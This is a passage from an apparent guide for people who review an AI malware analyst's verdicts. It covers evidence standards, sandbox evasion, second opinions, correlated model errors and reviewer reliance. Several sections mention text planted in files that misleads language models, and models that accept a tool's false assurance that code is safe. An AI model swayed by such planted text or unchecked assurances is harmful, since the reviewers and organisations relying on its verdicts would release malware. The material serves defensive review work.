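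### Rival explanations and the claims that matter

Before opening the report, the reviewer knows only that an unfamiliar Windows program arrived by email. It could be a tool that reads settings files, a similar tool that also checks a server for updates, malware that fetches commands from an attacker, or a working settings tool with malicious code added.

The last possibility affects what is worth checking. The report's most prominent claim, that the program reads settings files, could be perfectly true of malware. Confirming it would use up time and leave the verdict as uncertain as before. The claims to check are those that would overturn the verdict if they were false:

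- The program contacts no server.
- It does not run commands that it receives from outside.
- It does not read or change files unrelated to its job.
- The AI analyst examined the code that bears on these claims.

Only the first of these appears in the report. The reviewer has to supply the others, because an AI analyst that overlooked a kind of malicious behaviour is unlikely to mention it.

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution against being swayed by a result. They studied how AI agents solve reverse-engineering puzzles, and used a language model to judge how well each agent had understood the program. They removed the agent's final answer from the record, along with any sign of whether it was right, so that the judge could not infer understanding from success. The judge also had to quote the step that supported each favourable finding. It agreed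 with a human expert on 53 of 60 judgements, and was stricter than the expert in six of the seven disagreements. The study did not test a judge that was shown the outcome, so it doesn't show how much hiding the answer helped.

### What evidence each claim needs

What counts as evidence on each level of the evidence ladder depends on the claim.

| Claim | Text in the file | Reachable code | Observed behaviour |
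|---|---|---|---|
| It reads settings files | The words "config parser" | A function opens a file and splits it into names and values | A changed setting changes what the program does |
| It contacts a server | A web address | A function opens a connection to that address | The sandbox records the connection |
| It steals passwords | A label that mentions passwords | A function reads the browser's saved passwords and passes them to one that sends data | A decoy password turns up in an outgoing message |
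| It contacts no server | A note that there is no network activity | No reachable function can open a connection | Runs under several conditions produce no connection |

Under the rules Santos-Grueiro tested, code that the program refers to or can reach may support a hypothesis. To validate a claim, the code or behaviour must also match the claim, so a reachable function that merely refers to passwords is not enough.

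The evidence needed to check a claim therefore depends on its wording. Reachable code can show that a program is able to contact a server, but confirming that it did so requires a trustworthy record of the connection. An AI analyst may switch from the first claim to the second within a single sentence of its report.

The ladder works less well for claims that something never happens. For the first three claims in the table, one clear observation is the best evidence available. For the last claim, a run with no connection covers only the conditions of that run, while a complete reading of the reachable code would cover all conditions. A reviewer who always treats observed behaviour as the strongest evidence will put too much faith in a run that shows no connection.

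### Why a clean verdict is harder to check

If an AI analyst reports "This function steals passwords", the reviewer knows where to look and what to look for. If the function does read saved passwords and send them away, the reviewer can confirm the claim without reading the rest of the program. "No malicious behaviour found" gives no location, and it describes the search as much as the file, so it would be true even if the analyst had read nothing.

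A reviewer who checks only some of a program's functions can refute a clean verdict by finding a malicious one, but cannot prove the verdict. Suppose a program has 60 functions, one of which is malicious. A reviewer who reads 12 chosen at random has a 20% chance of finding it. In the other 80% of cases, the reviewer sees only harmless functions and may feel reassured.

Benkraouda and colleagues used puzzles in which each program hid a piece of text, and software could check immediately whether the agent had recovered it. A clean verdict has no hidden answer to compare it with, so an agent's success at such puzzles is weak evidence that its clean verdicts are reliable.

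Reports of malicious behaviour can also be hard to judge when the code is clear but its purpose is not. The harmless keyboard-shortcut tool that misled most of the experts in the malware classification game did intercept keystrokes. A reviewer could have confirmed the interception in minutes and still wrongly concluded that the tool was malicious.

Replacing the verdict that a program is clean with narrower statements, such as "no reachable code opens a network connection," also lets reviewers see what remains unchecked, like code the program downloads later.

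### Reading the code and designing a test

The list of network functions shows that functions 31 and 47 of the attachment can open connections and that the AI analyst retrieved neither. The reviewer opens both. Nothing in the program appears to call function 31. The program calls function 47 soon after it starts, but only if the computer belongs to a company network. Function 47 then fetches text from the web address and passes it to another function, which the decompiler has garbled.

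After a few minutes of reading, the reviewer has found that the program can contact a server, contrary to the report. The reviewer still can't tell whether the program is malicious, because a legitimate tool might contact a server to fetch new settings from its maker.

A useful test should give different results depending on which explanation is correct. The reviewer sets up an isolated computer that appears to belong to a company network and redirects the web address to a fake server. The server returns one line of text, a command to create an empty file with an unusual name. The file should appear if the program runs the text as a command, but not if it treats the text as settings.

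In this invented case the file appears, which would be very unlikely if the program were a harmless parser. If no file had appeared, the reviewer would have learned less, because the program might need its commands in another format. The reviewer would first have to check that the program had received the text, then work out from the code what format it needed. A test meant to refute a claim should include a way to confirm that it worked, because a test that didn't work may be mistaken for evidence that the claim is true.

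The file may really be malicious, so the test computer should have no route to the company's systems or the open internet. This contains the damage and avoids alerting the attacker. Running the file is worthwhile when the result could change the decision. For example, if the garbled function had been readable and had plainly run the downloaded text as a command, the reviewer could have rejected the clean verdict without running anything.

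### How little a quiet run proves

If the reviewer had begun with an ordinary sandbox run, the program would have skipped function 47, because the sandbox is not part of a company network. It would have read a settings file and closed. The record of the run would have been accurate and would have matched the AI analyst's report.

Estimates of how much malware avoids analysis in this way vary widely. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) collects several. In 2008, Chen and colleagues ran 6,900 malicious programs with and without monitoring tools, and found that 40% behaved less maliciously with the tools present. The following year, Bayer and colleagues found tricks aimed at their own sandbox in only 0.03% of about 900,000 samples. Another study found methods of detecting or resisting virtual machines (the simulated computers that many sandboxes rely on)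 in 81% of 883 samples.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the studies counted different things. Malware that looks for any virtual machine needs no trick aimed at a particular sandbox. None of these figures is a good estimate for an attachment that arrives today, but a simple calculation shows why the figure matters. If harmless programs always produce a quiet run, then

*chance of malware after a quiet run = (m × q) ÷ (m × q + 1 − m)*

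where *m* is the chance that the file was malicious before the run and *q* is the share of such malware that stays quiet in the sandbox. Suppose that one in five unfamiliar attachments is malicious.

| Share of malware that stays quiet | Chance that the attachment is malicious after a quiet run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 20% |

A sandbox run that shows no malicious behaviour is good evidence that a file isn't the kind of malware that rarely hides, but it may provide almost no evidence about malware from an attacker who has prepared for the sandbox. Repeating the run under the same conditions adds little, because malware that detected the sandbox the first time will probably detect it again.

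The length of the sandbox run also matters. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Does every second count?* (2021) that a run that is too short may end before malware shows its malicious behaviour, while longer runs reduce the number of files a sandbox can process in a day. A reviewer checking one suspicious file can use a longer run than an automated system processing thousands.

Running the program again under different conditions usually helps more than repeating the same run, particularly if the code suggests which conditions to change. The attachment checked for a company network, so the reviewer knew to imitate a computer on one. The reviewer should record the conditions with the result. For example, "No connection during a ten-minute run on a computer outside any company network" is true and unlikely to be mistaken for proof that the program never contacts a server.

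### What the AI analyst skipped, cut short or refused

A reviewer can use the activity log to see why an AI analyst stopped. Benkraouda and colleagues ran nine models on 88 puzzles and sorted the 852 failed runs by how they ended. In half, the model reached its spending limit. In 25% it gave up, in 19% it reached a limit on rounds of planning, and most of the rest ended in tool errors or timeouts. How a run ended depended heavily on the model. One model specialised for coding gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its spending limit in 95%.

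A reviewer should therefore check whether the AI analyst finished its work or hit a limit. If it hit a limit, they should identify which claims depended on the unfinished part. The same check applies to the other warning signs, such as a refusal or a truncated file.

A log can look complete even when the agent did not understand what it examined. On the harder of the two puzzle sets, the agents that failed had usually opened up the program but had not understood the details.

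| Stage reached, harder puzzles | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembled or decompiled the program | 64% | 82% |
| Recognised the main method it used | 76% | 46% |
| Worked out what a correct input had to satisfy | 49% | 19% |

The failed runs were more likely to include decompilation, so its presence in a log is weak evidence that the AI understood the code. A better sign is a specific statement about how the code works, which the reviewer can compare with the code. For function 47, the AI would need to state the condition under which the program calls it and what happens to the downloaded text.

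Long runs were not more thorough either. On the harder puzzles, the median successful run took 1.9 minutes and the median failed run took 12.2. Failed runs tended to repeat commands and reanalyse the whole program, while successful ones more often moved on to writing a script that used what the agent had learned. Writing the script may have contributed to success, or it may just be a sign that the agent already understood the program.

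Across several attempts to raise agents' time or spending limits or discourage them from giving up, the agents solved only 10% to 15% of the puzzles they had previously failed. They used older models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and current models may make better use of a larger budget. Even so, if an important function remains unexplained after one rerun, a person should probably read it before paying for another rerun. None of these puzzles tested clean verdicts, so the figures don't measure how often skipped work leads to a false clean verdict.

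### Recording the claims and reaching a decision

Santos-Grueiro's rules sort claims into a few categories, three of which are useful to a reviewer. A validated claim has evidence of the right kind. A hypothesis has some support but not enough to validate it, and an insufficient claim has too little support even to be treated as a serious possibility. The rules have no category for false claims, so a reviewer who finds that a claim is false can record its opposite as validated.

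| Claim about the attachment | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It reads settings files | Validated | A test with a changed settings file altered its behaviour |
| It can contact a server | Validated | The program calls function 47, and the test recorded a connection |
| It runs downloaded text as commands | Validated | The unusual file appeared |
| It checks for a company network to avoid sandboxes | Hypothesis | The code fits, but the attacker may simply want company computers |
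| It steals passwords | Insufficient | No code or observed behaviour shows this |

A claim rated "insufficient" may still be true. For example, an attacker who can send the program commands could tell it to steal passwords tomorrow. A claim may also lack support because of the tool that produced the evidence. Santos-Grueiro gave the models 16 cases in which a claim was true and the program contained suitable evidence for it. The rules validated the claim in all 16 when the evidence came from the analysis tool Ghidra, but in only nine with a second tool and five with a third.

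When the models combined the output of all three tools, the rules also validated a false claim in six of 32 cases where the program contained no attack. A status therefore shows only how well the evidence met a standard, so a person still has to read the code when a lot depends on the answer.

A claim that has lost its support may still appear elsewhere in the report. In Santos-Grueiro's test of false corroboration, the models' free-text answers repeated the false claim in all 32 cases, even where the separate check had downgraded it. The solution was to have ordinary software write the final report using only the checked claims and their statuses. A reviewer without such software should correct the summary as well as the list of claims, because most people will read the summary rather than the list.

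One validated claim is enough to reject the verdict that the attachment is clean. The reviewer blocks the file and passes the case to an incident response team, along with the test conditions and the unanswered questions. The reviewer doesn't need to find out first whether the program steals passwords.

Accepting a clean verdict takes more than rejecting one, because every claim on the reviewer's list has to hold. Reviewers can rarely examine every route through a program, so requiring complete proof would block most harmless programs. A reasonable compromise is to require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. If no reachable code appears to open a connection and the program opens none in varied runs, a team might release it to one restricted computer but still refuse to install it on a server that holds payroll data.

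### When a quick check is enough

These times are illustrative and assume a small program and an experienced reviewer. No study has measured them.

| Work | Quick check | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Write down rival explanations | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| List the claims and the evidence they need | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Search the log for skipped or unfinished work | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
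| Read the raw code or log entries | 4 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Design tests and run the file | None | 60 minutes |
| Record the claims and decide | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Total | 10 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |

A quick check can refute a report or expose a gap in it, but it can rarely show that a program is harmless. For the attachment, ten minutes would be enough to discover that the AI analyst had ignored function 47, which downloads text. That would justify a full check, because the verdict depends on what the program does with the text, and a quick reading can't determine that. Finding text addressed to a language model would also justify a full check.

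The possible damage matters as well. A full check is worth its cost when

*chance of malware × chance that the check reveals it × cost of a wrong release > cost of the check*

Suppose cleaning up after a wrong release would take 400 hours of staff time and a full check would reveal the malware 80% of the time. The additional two and a half hours are worthwhile if the chance of malware is above about 0.8%. If cleanup would take only 20 hours, the chance would have to be above about 16%.

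This calculation assumes that the team would otherwise release the file. If nobody needs the attachment, the team can leave it in quarantine and move on to another case. If somebody does need it, calling the supposed sender on a number from the company's own records may be more useful than another hour of reading code.

### Trials of listing competing hypotheses

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book published by the CIA, popularised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method intelligence agencies use to compare rival explanations. Analysts draw a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, then rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. They drop evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check how far the conclusion depends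 on a few critical items and list future signs that would confirm or undermine it.

Later trials do not support the description of ACH as "a surprisingly effective, proven process" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter that introduced the method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts to use ACH or work in their own way. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a man probably belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him.

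| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH drew people's attention to the evidence that best distinguished the hypotheses, but it didn't make them more accurate. It also seems to have distracted them from the base rate, meaning how common each possibility was. A security reviewer would make a similar mistake by forgetting how often similar attachments turn out to be malicious.

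The groups were too small to detect a modest difference in accuracy. Only five of the 25 analysts who used ACH followed its rule of counting evidence against each hypothesis and ignoring evidence for it, so the trial tested the method as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it.

ACH has not performed better in larger samples. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates six criminal cases with evidence of varying reliability. People who used ACH were no more consistent in their judgements than people who did not. They also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as though it favoured one of them. The study measured consistency because its cases had no known right answers.

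*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not improve accuracy and made people's probability estimates less coherent. ACH users also tended to count two pieces of evidence separately even when one completely duplicated the other. This is a serious weakness when an attacker may have planted some of the evidence.

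The scoring rule would be dangerous to rely on for clean verdicts. Suppose a reviewer applies it to the attachment before anyone has read function 47, and believes the planted note. The note and the quiet sandbox run would both count against the malware hypothesis, and nothing would yet count against the harmless-parser hypothesis. ACH would favour the harmless parser because nobody had looked for evidence against it.

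Supporters of ACH could reply that these trials were artificial. The researchers supplied the hypotheses, so people could not benefit from thinking of one they would otherwise have missed. The evidence was also fixed, whereas a reviewer can choose what to look for next. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method that fails on a neat problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. That is a good argument against the scoring rule, but a weaker one against listing rival hypotheses to choose the next test, which the trials did not examine.

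An alternative called "consider the opposite" has some support from a 1984 psychology study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, which Dhami and colleagues cite. People in the study were less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have responded if it had pointed the other way. If an AI analyst called a file benign because of a log, a reviewer could ask whether the same log would have seemed convincing if the analyst had called the file malicious.

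Models can keep lists of hypotheses too. Benkraouda and colleagues told four models to keep a list of established facts and open hypotheses while they worked. On the harder puzzles, the success rate rose from 48% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 28% to 31% for OpenAI's Codex, but fell from 39% to 34% for GPT-5 and from 34% to 27% for GPT-5.4. Each change amounts to two to four puzzles, and each model tried each puzzle only once, so the changes could easily be due to chance.

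### Which steps have been tested

| Step | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Write down rival explanations first | Trials of ACH found little benefit, and experiments on deciding before seeing AI advice had mixed results |
| List claims and state the evidence they need | Santos-Grueiro tested similar rules in software, not with human reviewers |
| Read the raw code or log | Expert practice. Physicians who inspected a model's sources still accepted some wrong answers |
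| Design a test that could refute the claim | Expert practice, with no trial among reviewers |
| Run the file in isolation | Standard practice, with well-documented limits |
| Look for skipped or unfinished work | Inferred from how AI agents fail |
| Record a status for each claim | Tested in software only |
| Decide or escalate | Untested as part of this procedure |

Software can carry out most of the steps with direct tests, such as matching evidence to claims and keeping downgraded claims out of the final report. A team could automate those first, giving its reviewers more time to read code and design tests. It could then try the full procedure on files whose answers it already knows, and drop any step that takes time without helping reviewers catch more errors.

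## Getting a second opinion that is independent

A reviewer without time for a full check may get a second opinion by running the AI analyst again, trying another model or analysis tool, or asking a colleague. For the held attachment, any of these might also indicate that the program is a harmless parser. That agreement is weaker evidence if the second opinion could be wrong for the same reason as the first.

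| Second opinion | Errors it may share with the first | Errors it may catch |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, run afresh | The model's blind spots, the tools' errors and the effect of planted text | Chance misreadings and mistakes carried over from earlier in the session |
| Another model | The tools' errors, mistakes common to most models, and planted text that misleads several models | Mistakes particular to the first model |
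| Another analysis tool | Text planted in the file, and misreadings by the model if the same one interprets the output | Decompiler errors and garbled strings |
| A colleague who has not seen the verdict | Gaps in the evidence, if they see only what the AI analyst collected, and patterns that mislead most experts | The model's mistakes in interpreting the evidence |

### How much agreement should change a reviewer's mind

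Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a program steals passwords, which is odds of 1 to 9. A report then says that it does. If such a report is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds by 4. For *n* independent reports of this quality,

*new odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 4ⁿ*

and the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
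|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| Three views of one source | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Reports about a claim are independent if learning that one is wrong doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong, whether the claim is true or false. Three tools that display the same label from the file are not independent at all, so the second and third add no evidence. A reviewer who counts them separately will be 88% sure of the claim when only 31% is justified.

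The multiplier of 4 is also too high if an attacker may have written the label. Someone who writes a malicious program has at least as much reason as an honest programmer to include a note calling it a harmless parser. Such a note has a multiplier of at most 1, so it doesn't raise the odds that the program is harmless, however many tools repeat it. A reviewer therefore has to judge how strong each piece of evidence is as well as how many separate pieces there are.

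### Counting evidence by origin

Software can do some of this counting. In Santos-Grueiro's test of false corroboration, a rule that counted records validated 32 false claims. A rule that grouped records by origin stopped all 32 without losing any true claims. Both rules judged the same drafts with the same citations, so the grouping alone caused the difference.

In this design, the model drafts a claim and cites the identifiers of the records that support it. Ordinary software then takes these steps:

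1. It looks up each identifier in a table that the model cannot edit, and downgrades the claim if one is missing.
2. It keeps only the records that support the claim and are of the right kind, such as reachable code for a claim about what the program can do.
3. It downgrades the claim if too few records remain.
4. It merges records that come from the same place in the file or the same event during a run.
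5. It merges any remaining records that the table traces back to a common source.
6. It counts what is left and applies the same threshold again. The claim is validated only if it still has enough support.

The record-counting rule uses only the first three steps. Both kinds of merging were necessary. In 16 of the 32 cases, the three tools displayed the same location in the file, and step 4 was enough to stop the false claim. In the other 16, the records came from different locations but had a common source. Those false claims were still validated after step 4, and step 5 stopped them.

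Santos-Grueiro tested eight of the programs by giving the models one tool's output at a time, and the rule that counts records validated the false claim in none of the 16 cases for each tool. It validated the claim only when the models received all three outputs together and cited more records. Using only one tool is a poor remedy, though, because with two of the three tools the rules failed to validate many true claims.

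An earlier experiment with 20 other programs gave a similar result. The counting rule validated 23 of 40 false claims and the grouping rule validated none, while both validated all 40 true claims. Santos-Grueiro then gave every record its own made-up origin and reran the grouping rule. It made the same decisions as the counting rule in all 384 reruns, so the protection came entirely from the table of origins.

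The rule's main limit is that it merges only records whose connection the software has recorded. If an attacker writes the same false label in two places, the rule may treat them as two origins. The connection is also lost if somebody pastes the tools' output into a plain-text summary before the check. Records that remain separate after grouping are therefore not necessarily independent. A cautious reviewer can treat all text that the file's author could have written as one source, wherever it appears. Nobody appears to have tested this stricter rule.

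### Another analysis tool

A second tool is most useful for catching the first tool's own errors. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes a system in which four AI agents analyse Mac malware, each using a different reverse-engineering tool. The agents work in sequence, and each accepts or rejects the earlier agents' findings and adds its own. They then review one another's claims in a different order.

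Comparing the tools' output exposed several mistakes. One tool had turned a slash in a server address into an underscore, but another extracted the address correctly. The agents also rejected a "download" command that appeared only because one tool had misinterpreted the code. Planted text is a different problem because a tool that works properly should reproduce it, so four good tools will all display the note in the attachment.

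Each agent sees what the earlier ones concluded, so their opinions are not independent, as SentinelOne acknowledges. In one test, only one tool's agent found some hidden strings at first. The others confirmed them after the system prompted them about whether the finding was real. Their agreement is good evidence if they found the strings with their own tools, but an agent that has already seen a suggested answer may just agree with it. SentinelOne gives examples of errors the system caught but no overall error rate.

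### When a model trusts a tool's reassurance

A model that reads a tool's conclusions may adopt them without checking. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They gave models notes from a static analysis tool and sometimes replaced the true notes with false ones. The false notes were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

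The two kinds of false note had opposite effects on the model they studied most, deepseek-chat:

| Function and false note | Correct with true notes | Correct with false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired, false alarm | 67% | 79% |

The false alarm apparently led the model to look for the check, which it then found, while the false assurance gave it a reason to stop looking. In its answers, the model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually have caught the false assurances but did not try.

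False assurances also significantly reduced accuracy, by 13 to 19 points, for four of the seven models the researchers added later. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations in the study.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, which could be chance. Checking the notes in a separate request worked better. The model first compared every note with the code, then judged the function with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On functions the researchers had not used before, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

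Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, and a careful reader could refute each one from the function alone. Real tools make other mistakes, some harder to spot. The experiment still suggests that when an AI analyst repeats a tool's claim that code is safe, it often has not checked the claim. A reviewer should count the tool and the analyst as one opinion unless the log contains a separate check.

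### Another run or another model

Running the same model in a new session removes the influence of its earlier conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the new session did not do significantly better than that. A new session therefore seems to help mainly when the alternative is a second review in the original session.

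On average, the new session found 1.4 of the five errors planted in each piece and reported 3.1 other problems. Those other problems were counted as false positives, though some may have been real errors that nobody had planted.

A second review adds more if it comes from a different model, provided that model is a good one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the same material. Two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model in a fresh session. The evidence is also weaker than the experiment's size suggests, because Song kept no raw output from the original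 model's reviews and had to exclude a run of doubtful origin.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies. If that pattern continues, replacing both models with more accurate ones will reduce the number of errors, but comparing their answers will reveal a smaller share of those that remain.

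In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting did not reliably select its answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models provides:

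*effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation of their errors)*

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, so together they were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of the models' errors were reasonable disagreements, because the task deliberately included ambiguous sentences and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

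At that correlation, three models provide about 1.7 effective votes. Using 1.7 instead of 3 in the password calculation gives a probability of about 53%, compared with 88% for independent reports. The formula was not designed for this, so the 53% is only a rough guide to how quickly shared errors reduce the value of agreement.

Some evidence suggests that models share blind spots in security and code review too. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found vulnerability samples on which every model it tested failed, including specialised ones. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code samples, and none of the models found anything in 19 of them. Adding a second model's findings to the first's lowered the F1 score from 0.365 to between 0.304 and 0.333, which the paper attributes to extra false findings. However, its breakdown of the score is unreliable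 because it shows the share of bugs found falling when the findings are pooled, which is impossible.

All these figures describe ordinary mistakes. An attacker can search for text that misleads several models at once, and the planted text that Crawford and McClure designed for one model also misled a larger one in 65% of cases. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a suspicious file is clean. Disagreement is more useful because at least one model must be wrong, which gives the reviewer a specific question to investigate.

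### AI critics of AI findings

Some systems ask a model to attack a finding rather than give a fresh opinion. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used such critics during a 31-day search for flaws in widely used software. Some critics saw only the claim, so the original argument could not sway them. They rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws. Critics from a different model family rejected about five more that had survived earlier stages, and found mistakes in three of 19 repairs that the first family had approved.

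The critics also agreed on false claims. Ten AI reviewers unanimously confirmed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library, that would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software responded to altered ones. All ten had made the same wrong assumption. A fresh session then disproved the flaw by compiling the library and running three test cases, in which the software gave identical responses where the attack needed a difference.

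In another case the critics unanimously rejected a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Agarwal overrode them, and an agent with a different task found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes. Agarwal did not measure how many other real flaws the critics discarded. The work was one person's project, and its method changed along the way, so it does not show how much each kind of critic contributed.

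Critics that try to disprove every suspected flaw protect developers from false alarms, but in malware triage the same instruction would favor verdicts of "harmless". A team worried about corrupted conclusions should instead tell the critic to disprove "harmless", and accept that it will raise more false alarms. In *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026), for example, multi-agent vulnerability detectors raised false alarms on 86 of 102 code samples in which the flaw had already been fixed.

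### A second human reader

The largest body of evidence on second opinions comes from breast cancer screening, where two people often read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see the first opinion, recalled another 612 women for tests, and 82 of them had cancer. The second reading therefore found 13% more cancers, with about six false alarms for each additional cancer.

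A machine can sometimes replace the second reader. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a review of older systems, describes a trial with 28,204 women. One reader with a computer aid found nearly the same number of cancers as two readers, but recalled 3.9% of the women, compared with 3.4% for two readers.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied what happens when the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. They used records of 1.1 million women in England, where a third reader or a group settled disagreements between the two. The table gives their estimates for women attending screening for the first time.

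| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, first opinion hidden | Second reader recalls, first opinion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Do not recall | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Seeing the first reader's decision to recall a woman made the second reader more likely to agree, so fewer doubtful cases went to the third reader. Where the first opinion was hidden, 22.1% of the women finally recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% where it was visible. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ. The screening centres were not assigned at random, and first readers also recalled fewer women where their opinion was hidden, so other differences between centres may explain part of the result.

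Seeing that the first reader had found nothing made no difference, which is the reverse of what Liu and Gao found in models. This is only mildly reassuring about clean verdicts, because readers already expect nearly every mammogram to be normal, so another opinion that it is normal adds little. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of screening without a third reader, in which blinded pairs detected 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs detected 76%.

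A second reviewer who relies on evidence the AI analyst chose is not independent, even if the analyst's verdict is hidden. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used an AI agent to test whether functions in public datasets contained the vulnerabilities listed for them. Two experts who co-wrote the paper reviewed 581 cases without seeing the agent's decisions. They supported its decision in 545 cases (94%), contradicted it in 12 and found too little evidence in 24.

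The experts worked from the code, inputs and logs that the agent had assembled. The agent agreed less often with earlier researchers who had labelled some of the same functions by their own methods: 77% of the time in one dataset and 78% in another. Part of this gap comes from different definitions of a vulnerable function, and two of the human teams agreed with each other only 77% of the time. But shared evidence can also hide an error. One dataset contained only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the flaw was in the missing part. The extract ran without problems, so a reviewer who saw only the extract would have had no reason to object.

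A second reviewer should therefore start from the original file and be free to gather other evidence. This takes about as long as the first review, so a team has to choose which cases to review twice. Suppose that each reviewer recognises half of the corrupted verdicts they check, and that two reviewers' misses are independent. Together they recognise 75%. In the earlier example, 60 single checks in the high-risk group cover an average of two corrupted verdicts, and reviewers recognise one of them. If two people check each file, the same effort covers 30 files with an average of one corrupted verdict, and reviewers recognise an average of 0.75.

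When files are equally risky, checking a new file catches more mistakes than checking the same file twice, even when the second opinion is fully independent. A second reader makes more sense for the few verdicts where a mistake would do serious harm.

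## Measuring whether reviewers' trust is calibrated

Asking reviewers how much they trust the AI analyst measures their attitude towards it. Reliance is whether a reviewer follows the AI analyst's conclusion in a particular case. A reviewer may distrust the system but accept its conclusions for lack of time, or rate it highly and still check every claim. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that people's trust ratings do not show whether they rely on a system appropriately. The experiment on persuasive explanations collected only trust ratings.

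### Two rates that overall agreement hides

Measuring reliance takes at least two numbers:

*acceptance of correct advice = correct conclusions accepted ÷ correct conclusions reviewed*

*acceptance of wrong advice = wrong conclusions accepted ÷ wrong conclusions reviewed*

A perfect reviewer would agree with the AI analyst 100% of the time when it is right and 0% of the time when it is wrong. Most teams will already have a simpler figure, the overall rate at which reviewers agree with the analyst. Eight of the 22 experiments reported this overall rate, but it can be the same for a good reviewer and a useless one.

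Suppose three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Carla, each see the same 100 conclusions, 10 of them wrong. Each case has only two possible answers, so overriding a conclusion either corrects an error or introduces one.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | 95% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 70% | 92.5% | 25% |
| Agrees with the AI overall, 10 wrong in 100 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
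| Right answers, 10 wrong in 100 | 88.5 | 84 | 97.5 |
| Right answers, 50 wrong in 100 | 62.5 | 50 | 87.5 |

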